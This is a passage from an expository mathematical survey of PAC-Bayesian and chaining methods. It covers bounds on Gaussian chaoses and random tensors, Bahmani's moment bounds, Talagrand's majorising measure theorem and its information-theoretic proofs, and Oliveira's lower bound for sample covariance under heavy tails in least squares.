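His bound also yields a short proof of a theorem that Rafał Latała published in 2006 on the moments of Gaussian chaoses, which are polynomials of the form A(g₁, …, g_k) in independent standard Gaussian vectors. For k = 2, the theorem bounds the p-th root of E|g₁′Ag₂|ᵖ by a constant times √p‖A‖_F + p‖A‖, where ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The proof is by induction on k. Inserting the last vector turns A into a Gaussian random tensor of order k − 1, and the bound on E‖T‖ with β = p controls the norms that arise. Latała controlled them with a long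 chaining argument.

Gaussian smoothing loses accuracy as the order k grows. If the entries are independent standard Gaussians and each index takes d values, σ_ℓ² is dˡ times the number of ways to choose ℓ positions out of k. The sum under the square root is β(1 + d/β)ᵏ, and the best β is (k − 1)d. For k = 10 the bound is 16.1√d, and for large k it grows like k√(ed).

Noise that is uniform on balls of radius ε does better. The divergence is at most kd ln(1 + 1/ε), the average of the product of the squared lengths is at most (1 + ε²)ᵏ, and the expected norm is at most

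√( 2kd(1 + ε²)ᵏ ln(1 + 1/ε) ).

With ε = 0.15 and k = 10 this is 7.1√d. Taking ε = 1/√k gives growth of order √(dk ln k).

Lin and Lu (2026) show in *Optimal fiber comparisons for random tensors* that the factor √(k ln k) is optimal for tensors with independent, identically distributed entries. A fibre of a tensor is the vector obtained by varying one index and fixing the rest. If the entries have mean zero and a finite first absolute moment, the expected injective norm is at most a constant times √(k ln k) times the expected length of the longest fibre. The constant does not depend on the dimensions or the distribution. Random-sign tensors in which each index takes two values attain this growth. Lin and Lu assume identically distributed entries but no exponential moments, and their proof combines truncation, an ε-net and a finite cover of the event that the large summands add up to too much.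 Aden-Ali's bound allows dependent entries but requires sub-Gaussian coefficients.

### A bound from p-th moments

Bahmani's variational tail bound, whose corner version gave estimates for the largest coordinate of a Gaussian vector, replaces exponential moments by p-th moments. Let ‖x‖ be any norm and let U be a random vector with a fixed distribution P₀, independent of the data. Define

ν = sup over ‖x‖ = 1 of 1/P₀(|U′x| ≥ 1).

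The reciprocal of ν is a covering probability: whatever x is, a random U satisfies |U′x| ≥ ‖x‖ with probability at least 1/ν. The main lemma states that for every p ≥ 1

E[‖X‖ᵖ] ≤ ν E[|U′X|ᵖ],

where the right-hand average is over both U and X. To prove it, fix x ≠ 0. By the definition of ν and Markov's inequality,

1/ν ≤ P₀(|U′x| ≥ ‖x‖) ≤ E₀[|U′x|ᵖ]/‖x‖ᵖ,

where E₀ is the average over U. Hence ‖x‖ᵖ ≤ ν E₀[|U′x|ᵖ] for every x. Now put x = X and average over X. Another use of Markov's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − exp(−t),

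‖X‖ ≤ exp(t/p) (ν E[|U′X|ᵖ])^{1/p}.

The number p plays the role of λ, and ln ν that of the divergence. If U is Gaussian with covariance κ₀²I and the norm is Euclidean, then 1/ν is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 1/κ₀ in absolute value. For small κ₀, ln ν is close to 1/(2κ₀²), which is the divergence for Gaussian smoothing of unit vectors with variance κ₀².

Now let X have mean zero and covariance Σ, and let h(p) be a non-decreasing function such that the p-th root of E|u′X|ᵖ is at most h(p)√(u′Σu) for every u and every p ≥ 2. Choosing κ₀² = 4/(3p), Bahmani obtains

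‖X‖ ≤ (2h(p)/√p) √(tr(Σ) + (p/2)‖Σ‖) exp((t + ln 2)/p)

for every fixed p ≥ 2, with probability at least 1 − exp(−t). If h(p) grows like √p or like p, this recovers the bounds for sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential vectors up to constants. For Gaussian vectors the loss is a factor of less than 5.

The standard PAC-Bayesian argument gives no bound for tails like exp(−√s), where h(p) grows like p² and no exponential moment exists. For these tails, Bahmani's bound with p = 2t is of order t^{3/2}√(tr(Σ) + t‖Σ‖). When X has few finite moments, it improves little on the bound h(p)√tr(Σ) exp(t/p), which follows from Minkowski's inequality applied to the squared coordinates of X. The improvement is a factor of roughly 2/√p, and it requires p and the effective rank to be large enough.

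For covariance matrices, Bahmani replaces U with the random matrix κ₀²GG′, where G is standard Gaussian. For any symmetric matrix A of norm 1, the probability that κ₀²|G′AG| ≥ 1 is at least exp(−4/(3κ₀²))/8. Taking p of order r + t then recovers Zhivotovskiy's covariance theorem up to constants, without the condition n ≥ 4r + t. The bound gains a factor √((r + t/2)/n) when that factor exceeds 1.

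The same method covers sample covariance matrices of vectors whose projections are merely sub-exponential, without truncation or chaining. For r ≤ n^{1/3}, the error is at most a constant, which depends on the tails, times

‖Σ‖ max{ (r + t + ln 8)²/n, √((r + t + ln 8)/n) }.

For t = r, the second term is larger, up to constants, exactly when n ≥ r³. Bahmani's bound then matches Zhivotovskiy's log-concave theorem in both rate and confidence. Zhivotovskiy's theorem needs only n of order r, so for r = 100 it needs on the order of a hundred samples, while Bahmani's bound needs on the order of a million to match it. But Zhivotovskiy's proof relies on Paouris's inequality, which uses log-concavity and not just sub-exponential projections. For r above n^{1/3} and moderate t, Bahmani's bound is of order ‖Σ‖r/n^{2/3}, which exceeds √(r/n)‖Σ‖ by a factor of √r/n^{1/6}, or 2.2 when r = 100 and n = 10,000.

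He also bounds sums Σⱼ ξⱼAⱼ, where the matrices Aⱼ are fixed and the coefficients ξⱼ may be dependent and have arbitrary moment growth. For Gaussian coefficients, the result agrees with Aden-Ali's matrix bound up to constants and, like that bound, is weak for diagonal matrices. The proof uses Latała's theorem on chaoses.

### Change of measure with other divergences

The change-of-measure inequality pairs the KL divergence with an exponential moment. Other divergences pair with ordinary moments. The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 is

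D_α(ρ, π) = (1/(α − 1)) ln E_π[(dρ/dπ)^α].

For any p > 1, take α = p/(p − 1). Hölder's inequality then gives

E_ρ[g] ≤ (E_π[|g|ᵖ])^{1/p} exp(D_α(ρ, π)/p).

For two Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix, D_α is α times the KL divergence, so the last factor is exp(KL(ρ, π)/(p − 1)).

A finite KL divergence is not enough for such an inequality, because E_ρ[g] can be infinite even when KL(ρ, π) and the p-th moment of g under π are both finite. Bahmani gets around this by bounding the median of g under ρ. Call the median m and suppose m > 0. The event g ≥ m has probability at least 1/2 under ρ. Let q be its probability under π. Passing from the full distributions to this one event cannot increase the KL divergence, so if q < 1/2,

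KL(ρ, π) ≥ kl(1/2, q) = −½ ln(4q(1 − q)),

which implies q ≥ exp(−2KL(ρ, π))/4. By Markov's inequality, q is also at most E_π[max(g, 0)ᵖ]/mᵖ. Together these give

m ≤ (E_π[max(g, 0)ᵖ])^{1/p} exp((2KL(ρ, π) + 2 ln 2)/p).

Bahmani also proves a version with D_α(ρ, π) + (α/(α − 1)) ln 2 in place of 2KL(ρ, π) + 2 ln 2, for any α > 1, which need not match p. His result uses the smaller of the two expressions. Because the last factor is deterministic, taking the supremum over a family of posteriors and then averaging over the data bounds the expected supremum of the medians.

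The table shows the factor by which each inequality multiplies the p-th moment term when ρ and π are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix and KL(ρ, π) = 50, the value for smoothing unit vectors with σ = 0.1. The Rényi version for the median uses α = 1.12, which is nearly optimal.

| Inequality | p = 10 | p = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hölder, for the mean | 259 | 1.7 |
| Bahmani with Rényi divergence, for the median | 516 | 1.9 |
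| Bahmani with KL divergence, for the median | 25,300 | 2.8 |

Hölder's inequality is the best of the three for these Gaussians, but the KL version applies even when the Rényi divergence of every order above 1 is infinite. All three factors become moderate only when p is comparable to the divergence. Data with ten finite moments therefore give a useful bound only if the smoothing distributions stay close to the prior.

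## Chaining and majorising measures

Noise of a single width works poorly for a process that satisfies only a Lipschitz condition. In the earlier example, narrow noise made the divergence large, wide noise made the smoothing error large, and the best width gave a bound that shrank only like n^(−1/4). Chaining, the classical method for bounding suprema, avoids this trade-off by approximating every index point at many resolutions. Several authors have built it into PAC-Bayesian bounds.

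### From one net to many

Let Z(t) be a Gaussian process with mean zero on a finite index set T, and measure the distance between two indices by d(s, t) = √(E[(Z(s) − Z(t))²]). The argument also covers sub-Gaussian increments, with d(s, t)² as the variance proxy. Let D be the diameter of T, and let N(ε) be the smallest number of points in an ε-net of T. For k = 0, 1, 2, …, choose a smallest net T_k at distance D/2ᵏ, and write t_k for the point of T_k closest to t. The net T_0 has one point, so t_0 is the same for every t. Then

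Z(t) − Z(t_0) = Σ_{k≥1} [Z(t_k) − Z(t_{k−1})].

The points t_k and t_{k−1} are at most 3D/2ᵏ apart, and at most N(D/2ᵏ)² such pairs exist. The bound σ√(2 ln N) on the expected maximum of N variables therefore limits the k-th term to 6(D/2ᵏ)√(ln N(D/2ᵏ)) on average, for all t at once. Since N(ε) grows as ε falls, adding the terms gives Dudley's theorem:

E[sup_t Z(t)] ≤ 6 Σ_{k≥1} (D/2ᵏ)√(ln N(D/2ᵏ)) ≤ 12 ∫₀^∞ √(ln N(ε)) dε.

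Fine nets have many points, but the increments between them have small variance, so the union bound over them costs little.

Suppose that the Lipschitz process on the unit sphere in 100 dimensions also has sub-Gaussian increments with standard deviation ‖v − w‖/√n. For n = 10,000, Dudley's theorem with the constant 12 bounds its expected supremum by about 1.6, which is worse than the 0.63 from a single width. For n = 1,000,000, Dudley's bound is 0.16 and the single-width bound is 0.20. The ratio between them keeps growing with n, because Dudley's bound shrinks like n^(−1/2), faster than the single-width bound.

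Vladimir Sudakov proved a lower bound for Gaussian processes of a constant times ε√(ln N(ε)) for each ε. In *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024*, Guédon and Prochno (2024) describe Dudley's bound as the area under the curve √(ln N(ε)) and Sudakov's as the area of the largest rectangle that fits beneath it.

### A finite supremum with an infinite integral

The gap between the area and the rectangle can be infinite. Let g₁, g₂, … be independent standard Gaussian variables, and let Z(k) = g_k/√(ln(k + 1)). This is the process x′v_k for the points v_k = e_k/√(ln(k + 1)).

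By the union bound, the probability that some Z(k) exceeds u is at most Σ_k (k + 1)^(−u²/2), which is 0.65 at u = 2 and 0.055 at u = 3. Integrating this bound shows that the expected supremum is below 2.3. The supremum is at least √2 with probability 1, because g_k/√(2 ln k) comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often.

Any two of the first m points are at least √(2/ln(m + 1)) apart, so a ball of less than half that radius contains at most one of them. Hence N(ε) ≥ m whenever ε < 1/√(2 ln(m + 1)). This means √(ln N(ε)) is at least about 0.7/ε for small ε, so its integral down to zero diverges. For the first n points the integral grows only like ln ln n, which is 2.6 for a million points.

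The point v_k makes a substantial contribution at only one scale, around 1/√(ln(k + 1)), but Dudley's integral adds up the largest contribution at every scale, even though these contributions come from different points.

The earlier PAC-Bayesian bound for Gaussian coordinates with these standard deviations covers this set without a net. It used point masses, prior weights proportional to 1/(k + 1)² and a λ fixed in advance for each k. At 95% confidence, it stayed at 3.83 regardless of the number of points.

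With point masses, no single λ gives a finite bound that holds for every k. With prior weights 1/(k + 1)², the bound for v_k is λ/(2 ln(k + 1)) + (2 ln(k + 1) + ln(1/δ))/λ, which tends to infinity with k. Changing the prior does not help, because at least one of the first n points has weight at most 1/n. The bound for that point is at least ln n/λ, and the bound for v₁ is at least λ/(2 ln 2), so for any λ the larger of the two is at least √(ln n/(2 ln 2)). This happens because points with small variance and large divergence need a large λ, while v₁ needs a small one.

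### Majorising measures

Chaining itself can avoid the loss if the supremum over t comes after the sum over scales. The generic chaining functional does this:

γ₂(T) = inf sup_t Σ_{k≥0} 2^{k/2} d(t, T_k),

where d(t, T_k) is the distance from t to the nearest point of T_k. The infimum is over all sequences of subsets T_k such that T_0 has one point and T_k at most 2^(2ᵏ). Putting the supremum inside the sum would give Dudley's bound again, up to a constant.

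An older form replaces the nets by one probability distribution μ on T. Let B(t, r) be the ball of radius r around t, and let

I_μ(t) = ∫₀^D √(ln(1/μ(B(t, r)))) dr.

The Fernique–Talagrand functional F(T) is the infimum over μ of sup_t I_μ(t), and a μ that makes this supremum finite is a majorising measure. Talagrand's theorem states that for every Gaussian process with mean zero

c F(T) ≤ E[sup_t Z(t)] ≤ C F(T),

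with universal constants c and C. The same holds with γ₂(T) in place of F(T).

Xavier Fernique proved the upper bound and conjectured the lower bound in the 1970s. Guédon and Prochno recount that many others considered majorising measures exotic, and that Gilles Pisier kept pressing Michel Talagrand until Talagrand proved the conjecture in 1985.

Majorising measures and PAC-Bayesian priors both spread mass over the index set before the data are observed, and both give bounds that grow with the logarithm of one over that mass. If the posterior is the prior π restricted to B(t, r), a PAC-Bayesian bound contains ln(1/π(B(t, r))) at the one radius the analyst chose, whereas I_μ(t) contains the square root of such a logarithm at every radius. In *Majorizing Measures, Codes, and Information*, Chu and Raginsky (2023) interpret ln(1/μ(B(t, r))) as roughly the number of bits needed to locate t to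 within r, given μ, and credit the idea to a little-noticed preprint by Andreas Maurer.

A good prior can be a bad majorising measure, because μ has to work at every scale. In the example, the ball of radius r around v_k, for r above √(2/ln(k + 1)), contains all points near the origin. Weights proportional to 1/(k + 1)² give these points a total mass of about exp(−1/r²) or less. The integrand is then about 1/r, and I_μ(v_k) grows without limit as k increases. Weights proportional to 1/((k + 1) ln²(k + 1)) give the points near the origin mass of order r², so the integrand at these radii is about √(ln(1/r²)). These weights also leave enough mass at v_k itself for the small radii, so I_μ stays bounded.

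If the measure could differ at each scale, with the supremum inside the integral, this would lead back to Dudley's bound. Block, Dagan and Rakhlin show in *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning* (2021) that the resulting notion of size at radius r lies between N(2r) and N(r). They also call constructing a good μ for a given function class notoriously difficult.

### Chaining by change of measure

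The upper bound in Talagrand's theorem follows from the change-of-measure inequality, applied once per scale. Let r_k = D/2ᵏ, let ρ_k be μ restricted to B(t, r_k), and let A_k(t) be the average of Z under ρ_k. Since the ball of radius D is all of T, A_0 does not depend on t and has mean zero. As k grows, A_k(t) approaches Z(t), so it is enough to bound the differences A_k(t) − A_{k−1}(t).

Draw s from ρ_k and s′ from ρ_{k−1} independently. They are at most 3r_k apart, and Y = (Z(s) − Z(s′))/d(s, s′) is a standard Gaussian variable for each fixed pair of distinct points. Applying the inequality to Y²/4, with two independent draws from μ as the reference, gives

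E_ρ[Y²]/4 ≤ 2 ln(1/μ(B(t, r_k))) + ln W_k,

where W_k is the average of exp(Y²/4) under the reference. It does not depend on t, and its mean over the data is at most √2. Taking square roots,

|A_k(t) − A_{k−1}(t)| ≤ 6r_k √(2 ln(1/μ(B(t, r_k))) + ln W_k).

Summing over k and averaging over the data gives E[sup_t Z(t)] ≤ 17 sup_t I_μ(t) + 4D. The diameter D is at most 2.5 sup_t I_μ(t) for every μ, so the last term changes only the constant. Working with Y² removes the need for λ, which would otherwise have to be fixed in advance for every point and scale.

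Chu and Raginsky (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, recover the Fernique–Talagrand upper bound by this route, which they call chaining in the space of measures. They use a change-of-measure lemma that also covers other tails, and apply the same method to learning algorithms, where the process is the generalisation gap and the random index is the algorithm's output.

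PAC-Bayesian learning bounds had already absorbed chaining. Audibert and Bousquet (2007), in *Combining PAC-Bayesian and Generic Chaining Bounds*, divide the set of predictors into finer and finer cells and choose a prior π_j for each scale j. They replace the posterior ρ by its projection ρ_j, which moves the mass of each cell to one representative. Audibert (2010), in *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits*, gives a simplified form of the result. For losses in [0, 1], the excess of the risk over the empirical risk, both relative to the best predictor in the class, is at most

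(4/√n) Σ_{j≥1} √(D_j (KL(ρ_j, π_j) + ln(j(j + 1)/δ)))

plus a second sum that is usually smaller. Here D_j is the average squared difference in loss between successive approximations of a predictor drawn from ρ.

If ρ is a point mass on one predictor, KL(ρ_j, π_j) is the logarithm of one over the prior mass of that predictor's cell, which is finite at every scale, whereas the ordinary divergence from a prior with a density would be infinite. Small cells have a large divergence but also a small D_j, and the sum converges when D_j falls fast enough. Audibert and Bousquet describe the result as the first PAC-Bayesian bound to remain finite for a single predictor. However, D_j cannot be computed from the sample because it depends on the unknown distribution P.

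The method also bears on the factor ln n in McAllester's bound. With only one scale, Audibert and Bousquet obtain

E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[r] + C√((KL(ρ, π) + ln(2/δ))/n)

for all ρ, with a constant C and no ln n. Maurer's limit on the binary-kl proof therefore does not apply to the square-root form, at the price of a larger constant.

Clerico, Shidani and colleagues (2022), in *Chained Generalisation Bounds*, assume a bounded gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, instead of a bounded loss, and add up one ordinary PAC-Bayesian bound per net. They need no second sample or average distances. With suitable priors, each divergence is at most the logarithm of the number of points in the net, so the total can be finite even for a deterministic algorithm. The analyst must choose a λ_k for every scale before seeing the data, a choice they call delicate.

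They find no general answer to whether a chained bound is tighter than an ordinary one. One of their toy examples bounds the expected gap using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one must move mass to turn one distribution into another. The single observation x is uniform between −θ and θ, the loss is (w − x)²/2, and the algorithm returns w = x. The gap is θ²/3, the ordinary bound is 2θ/3, and the chained bound is about 2.35θ². For θ = 1/64, the gap is 0.00008, the ordinary bound is 0.010 and the chained bound is 0.0006. For θ = 1/2, the ordinary bound is tighter, at 0.33 compared with 0.59. Chaining helps when the algorithm's outputs lie close together, because the coarse nets then contain no information about the data.

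### Lower bounds from information theory

The lower bound in Talagrand's theorem is much harder to prove than the upper bound, and Talagrand's proofs combine greedy partitions of T with Sudakov's inequality. *On the subgaussian comparison theorem* (2025) reports Fernique's intuition that the majorising measure should be closely related to the distribution of the point where the process is largest. Liu proves a theorem that starts from such a distribution.

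Fix a distribution μ on a finite T and consider all random indices τ with distribution μ. Such a τ may depend on the process in any way. For a Gaussian process, Liu shows that

sup_τ E[Z(τ)] and ∫₀^∞ √(i_μ(σ)) dσ

agree up to universal constants. Here i_μ(σ) is the smallest mutual information between two random points that both have distribution μ and whose mean squared distance is at most σ². Information theorists know such quantities as rate-distortion functions. They measure how much information one needs to describe a random point to within σ on average.

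The integral can be compared with E[Z(τ)] for two points at distance D, each with probability 1/2. The τ that maximises E[Z(τ)] picks the point with the larger value, which gives E[Z(τ)] = D/√(2π) ≈ 0.40D. In the integral, the second point that minimises the mutual information equals the first except with probability σ²/D². The mutual information is then ln 2 minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with that probability, and the integral is about 0.36D.

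Liu's proof takes many independent copies of the process and indexes them by long sequences of points in which each t occurs with frequency μ(t). Permuting the positions turns any such sequence into any other, so the new process is stationary even if the original was not. Dudley's integral is therefore sharp for it, and the covering numbers become mutual informations. To reach F(T), Liu takes the worst μ, uses a minimax theorem to exchange a supremum and an infimum, and compares the information with ln(1/μ(B(t, r))).

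Zadik (2026), in *A Bayesian Proof and Interpretation of Talagrand's Majorizing Measure Theorem*, replaces the first half of this argument by a problem of estimation. Represent the process as Z(t) = x′t, with x a standard Gaussian vector and T a finite set of vectors. Draw θ from a distribution π on T and observe Y = sθ + x, where s ≥ 0 is the strength of the signal. The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂_s is the point u in T that maximises Y′u − s‖u‖²/2. Then, for every π,

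E[sup_t x′t] = ½ ∫₀^∞ E‖θ − θ̂_s‖² ds.

To prove it, fix θ and x and let Φ(s) be the maximum over u in T of x′(u − θ) − s‖u − θ‖²/2. The estimate θ̂_s attains this maximum, so the slope of Φ at s is −½‖θ̂_s − θ‖². As s grows, Φ(s) falls to zero, because u = θ gives the value zero and the penalty on every other u grows. So Φ(0) is half the integral of the squared error over s. The mean of Φ(0) is the expected supremum of x′u over T, because x′θ has mean zero. When T consists of two points at distance D, the estimate is wrong with probability P(g > sD/2), where g is standard Gaussian, and half the integral of D²P(g > sD/2) over s is again D/√(2π).

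The posterior mean has the smallest mean squared error of any estimator. Let m(s) be that error and J(s) the mutual information between θ and Y. The expected supremum is then at least ½∫m(s) ds, and J′(s) = s m(s) by a formula of Dongning Guo, Shlomo Shamai and Sergio Verdú. A fresh draw from the posterior has distribution π and mean squared error 2m(s), and its mutual information with θ is at most J(s). So 2m(s) ≥ δ(J(s))², where δ(a) is the smallest root-mean-square distance possible with information a.

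Let s_a be the strength at which J reaches a. For s < s_a, J′(s) ≥ s δ(a)²/2, and integrating gives s_a ≤ 2√a/δ(a). Therefore

∫m(s) ds = ∫da/s_a ≥ ∫δ(a)/(2√a) da = ∫√(i_π(r)) dr,

where the last step computes the same area in two ways. The expected supremum is at least half of Liu's integral for every π, and Liu's minimax argument completes the proof. Zadik reads the best π as a least favourable prior, the one that makes the integrated error of the optimal estimator largest.

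Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026) extend the lower bound beyond Gaussian vectors in *A remark on the majorizing measures theorem for general processes*. They prove that E[sup_t x′t] is at least a constant times γ₂(T)/√K if the KL divergence between the distributions of x + a and x + b is at most K‖a − b‖² for all a and b. Gaussian vectors satisfy this condition with K = 1/2, and vectors with independent double-exponential coordinates also satisfy it.

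A small shift of a vector of random signs makes the divergence infinite, and the lower bound fails for such vectors. Over the cross-polytope in d dimensions, the supremum for random signs is exactly 1, while γ₂ is of order √(ln d). The Bernoulli conjecture, which Talagrand states in a monograph, gives the right formula for random signs. Witold Bednorz and Rafał Latała proved it in 2014, and *A Bayesian Proof of the Bernoulli Theorem* (2026) takes the newer approach to the same result. Liu reports that an internal model at OpenAI has also produced a short proof, which relies on a comparison theorem derived from his own. Zadik describes the problem for dependent vectors with log-concave distributions as a major open direction.

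### What one change of measure can reach

Gaussian smoothing is sharp up to constants exactly when T fits into an ellipsoid whose expected supremum is not much larger than that of T. To see this, let x be a standard Gaussian vector, and smooth each point v of T with N(v, C), using the prior N(0, C) and the same covariance matrix C for every v. Let M be the largest value of v′C⁻¹v over T. Choosing the best λ and making the noise ever wider gives the bound √(M tr(C)). This is larger than the expected supremum over the ellipsoid v′C⁻¹v ≤ M, which contains T, by a factor of at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. Balls, ellipsoids and the index set of the covariance bound meet this criterion, but the cross-polytope does not. For the first 10,000 of the points v_k, the best ellipsoid gives a bound of about 35, while the expected supremum is below 2.3.

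Other smoothing distributions do much better. For the points v_k, even a single λ is enough once the point masses go. Let p = ln 2/ln(k + 1), and let ρ_k put probability p on the longer vector v_k/p and the rest on the origin. Its mean is v_k, so the smoothing error is zero, and its mean squared length is 1/ln 2 for every k. Give the origin prior weight 1/2 and v_k/p weight 1/(2(k + 1)²). The divergence is then at most 3 ln 2, and the expected supremum is at most

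λ/(2 ln 2) + 3 ln 2/λ = √6 ≈ 2.45

for the best λ.

The same device works for every finite set T. Take nets T_k with at most 2^(2ᵏ) points, as in the definition of γ₂, and let S be the largest value over t of Σ_{k≥1} 2^{k/2}‖t_k − t_{k−1}‖. The smoothing distribution for t − t_0 puts probability ‖t_k − t_{k−1}‖/(S 2^{k/2}) on the vector of length S 2^{k/2} in the direction of t_k − t_{k−1}, for each k, and the rest on the origin. Its mean is t − t_0 and its mean squared length is at most S². Let the prior put weight 1/2 on the origin and spread weight 2^(−k−1) evenly over the vectors of level k. The divergence is again at most 3 ln 2, and so

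E[sup_t x′t] ≤ S√(6 ln 2) ≈ 2.04 S.

For the best nets, S is at most (1 + √2)γ₂(T). By Talagrand's theorem, one change of measure with one λ can therefore bound the expected supremum of any Gaussian process to within a universal constant factor. The proof does not make the prior easy to find, because the construction starts from nets that are already nearly optimal.

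## Least squares with heavy-tailed data

The covariance bounds for sub-Gaussian and log-concave data limit both how much the sample covariance matrix overestimates the true one and how much it underestimates it. Limiting overestimation requires light tails, because a single very large observation can inflate the sample covariance matrix. Least-squares regression is harmed only when the sample covariance is too small in some direction. One change of measure bounds this error at the right order, even when the data have only four finite moments.

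### The error of least squares

Let X be a random vector of d covariates and Y a real response. A linear predictor X′β has risk R(β) = E[(Y − X′β)²]. Write β* for the minimiser, Σ for E[XX′], which we take to be invertible, and e = Y − X′β* for the error that remains. Minimality of β* implies E[eX] = 0, and nothing below requires the true relation between X and Y to be linear. For every β,

R(β) − R(β*) = (β − β*)′Σ(β − β*).

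Ordinary least squares picks the β̂ with the smallest empirical risk on n independent examples. Write Σ̂ for (1/n) Σᵢ XᵢXᵢ′ and w = β̂ − β*. Setting the gradient of the empirical risk to zero gives Σ̂w = (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢXᵢ. Let Z̄ be the average of the vectors Zᵢ = Σ^{-1/2}eᵢXᵢ. Multiplying by w′ and using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

w′Σ̂w = (Σ^{1/2}w)′Z̄ ≤ √(w′Σw) ‖Z̄‖.

Now suppose that v′Σ̂v ≥ (1 − a)v′Σv for every v, for some a < 1. Then

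R(β̂) − R(β*) = w′Σw ≤ ‖Z̄‖²/(1 − a)².

If the noise e is independent of X with mean zero and variance σ², the mean of ‖Z̄‖² is σ²d/n, the usual rate for d coefficients. The remaining task is to control the factor (1 − a)², which requires a lower bound on v′Σ̂v. No upper bound is needed, because the data determine the coefficients better than usual in directions where the sample covariance is too large. The lower bound must hold for all v at once because w depends on the sample.

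### Why sums of squares rarely fall short

For a fixed v, v′Σ̂v is the average of the non-negative variables (v′Xᵢ)². The inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, which gave risk bounds for unbounded losses, shows that any W ≥ 0 satisfies

E[exp(−sW)] ≤ exp(−sE[W] + s²E[W²]/2) for all s > 0.

By the exponential method, the average of n independent copies of W falls below E[W] − √(2tE[W²]/n) with probability at most exp(−t). This Gaussian bound on the lower tail requires only a finite second moment. As with unbounded losses, the upper tail has no such bound.

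For W = (v′X)² the second moment is a fourth moment of the data. Let h be a number such that

√(E[(v′X)⁴]) ≤ h v′Σv for every v.

The constant h is at least 1 by Jensen's inequality and does not change under invertible linear maps of X. It equals √3 for Gaussian data and 3 for the multivariate Student distribution with five degrees of freedom, whose fifth moments are infinite. Under this condition, for any fixed v, v′Σ̂v ≥ (1 − h√(2t/n))v′Σv with probability at least 1 − exp(−t).

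With 10,000 observations from that Student distribution, the probability that v′Σ̂v falls below half its mean is at most exp(−n/(8h²)), which is below 10⁻⁶⁰. The probability that at least one observation alone contributes at least the full mean to v′Σ̂v is about 5 in a million, and it falls only like n^(−3/2) as n grows.

### Oliveira's theorem

Oliveira extends the bound from one direction to all of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, every v satisfies

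v′Σ̂v ≥ (1 − 7h√((d + 2 ln(2/δ))/n)) v′Σv.

The same holds for averages of independent, identically distributed positive semidefinite matrices Aᵢ, with (v′Aᵢv)² in place of (v′Xᵢ)⁴.

For Gaussian data with d = 20, δ = 0.05 and n = 100,000, the error term 7√3 × √(27.4/100,000) is 0.20, so the sample covariance is at least 0.80 times the true one in every direction. The actual smallest ratio is close to (1 − √(d/n))² ≈ 0.97. For the Student distribution above, the guaranteed factor is 0.65. The theorem gives no information until n exceeds 49h²(d + 2 ln(2/δ)), which is about 4,000 in the Gaussian case and 12,000 in the Student case.

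The constant 49 is larger than necessary, but the factor h² is needed. A covariate that equals h or −h with probability 1/(2h²) each, and is zero otherwise, has variance 1 and fourth moment h². All n observations are zero with probability (1 − 1/h²)ⁿ, roughly exp(−n/h²), and the sample covariance is then zero in that direction. Any bound that holds with probability 1 − δ therefore needs n to be at least of order h² ln(1/δ). Oliveira also points out that the dependence on accuracy is optimal for independent coordinates.

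### The proof

Change coordinates so that Σ = I, which leaves h as it was. It is then enough to treat unit vectors v. The prior is N(0, I/d) and the smoothing distribution is N(v, I/d), with divergence d/2. For λ > 0, the process

Z(θ) = λE[(θ′X)²] − λθ′Σ̂θ − (λ²/(2n))E[(θ′X)⁴]

satisfies the exponential-moment condition, by the lower-tail inequality with s = λ/n for each example.

Averaging θ′Σ̂θ over the noise gives v′Σ̂v + tr(Σ̂)/d. The PAC-Bayes theorem therefore yields, for all unit v at once and with probability at least 1 − exp(−t),

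v′Σ̂v ≥ 1 − T − λM/(2n) − (d + 2t)/(2λ),

where T = tr(Σ̂)/d − 1 and M is the average of E[(θ′X)⁴] under the smoothing distribution.

The term T has the wrong sign. A few extremely long observations make the trace large and the bound vacuous, although they do not reduce v′Σ̂v itself. Oliveira removes the problem by truncation, shortening each Xᵢ with ‖Xᵢ‖² > R until its squared length is R. This can only reduce v′Σ̂v, so a lower bound for the shortened data also holds for the original data.

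By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the estimate E‖X‖⁴ ≤ h²d², truncation lowers the mean of (v′X)² by at most h²d/R. Truncation also bounds the squared lengths, so Bennett's inequality gives T ≤ h√(2t/n) + 2Rt/(3dn) with probability at least 1 − exp(−t). The best R minimises the sum of the two terms that contain it, h²d/R and 2Rt/(3dn), and the minimum is 2h√(2t/(3n)).

To bound M, we fix an observation x. Under the smoothing distribution, θ′x is Gaussian with mean v′x and variance ‖x‖²/d. A Gaussian variable with mean a and variance s² has fourth moment a⁴ + 6a²s² + 3s⁴, and averaging this over the data gives M ≤ 10h². Oliveira uses the cruder bound 24h². With the best choice of λ, this bound contributes h√(24(d + 2t)/n). Setting t = ln(2/δ) completes the proof.

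The three contributions sum to at most 7.06 h√((d + 2t)/n). Oliveira gets 7 by dropping the term h√(2t/n) in the last line, but the theorem is correct as stated, because M ≤ 10h² brings the total constant down to 5.4.

### Nets and chaining

As noted earlier, an ε-net argument would need an upper bound on the quadratic form, which four moments do not provide with high confidence. The upper bound enters through ‖Σ̂‖ when one passes from the nearest net point w to v:

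√(v′Σ̂v) ≥ √(w′Σ̂w) − ε√‖Σ̂‖.

The same problem arises at every scale of a chaining argument, because the increments (v′X)² − (w′X)² can take either sign and the inequality for non-negative variables therefore does not apply.

An outlier of length L adds L²/n to the largest eigenvalue of Σ̂, roughly, but only L²/(nd) to the trace term in Oliveira's proof.

The net argument works after truncation, but with an extra logarithm in the bound. The largest eigenvalue of the truncated matrix is at most its trace, which is close to or below d with high probability. A net with ε = 1/√n then controls the term ε√‖Σ̂‖, and the logarithm of its size is at most d ln(1 + 2√n). The resulting error is of order h√(d ln n/n). In the Gaussian example this crude argument gives a factor of about 0.88, better than the theorem's 0.80, because the logarithm weakens the bound less there than Oliveira's constants do.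 Smoothing gives a better rate for large n.

### Confidence for ordinary least squares

To turn the lower bound into a risk bound, Oliveira needs to control ‖Z̄‖ as well. Let Λ be the covariance matrix of Z = Σ^{-1/2}eX, and suppose that the projections v′Z have 2q finite moments for some q ≥ 2, comparable to their variances. For any a and η between 0 and 1 and all sufficiently large n, with probability at least 1 − δ,

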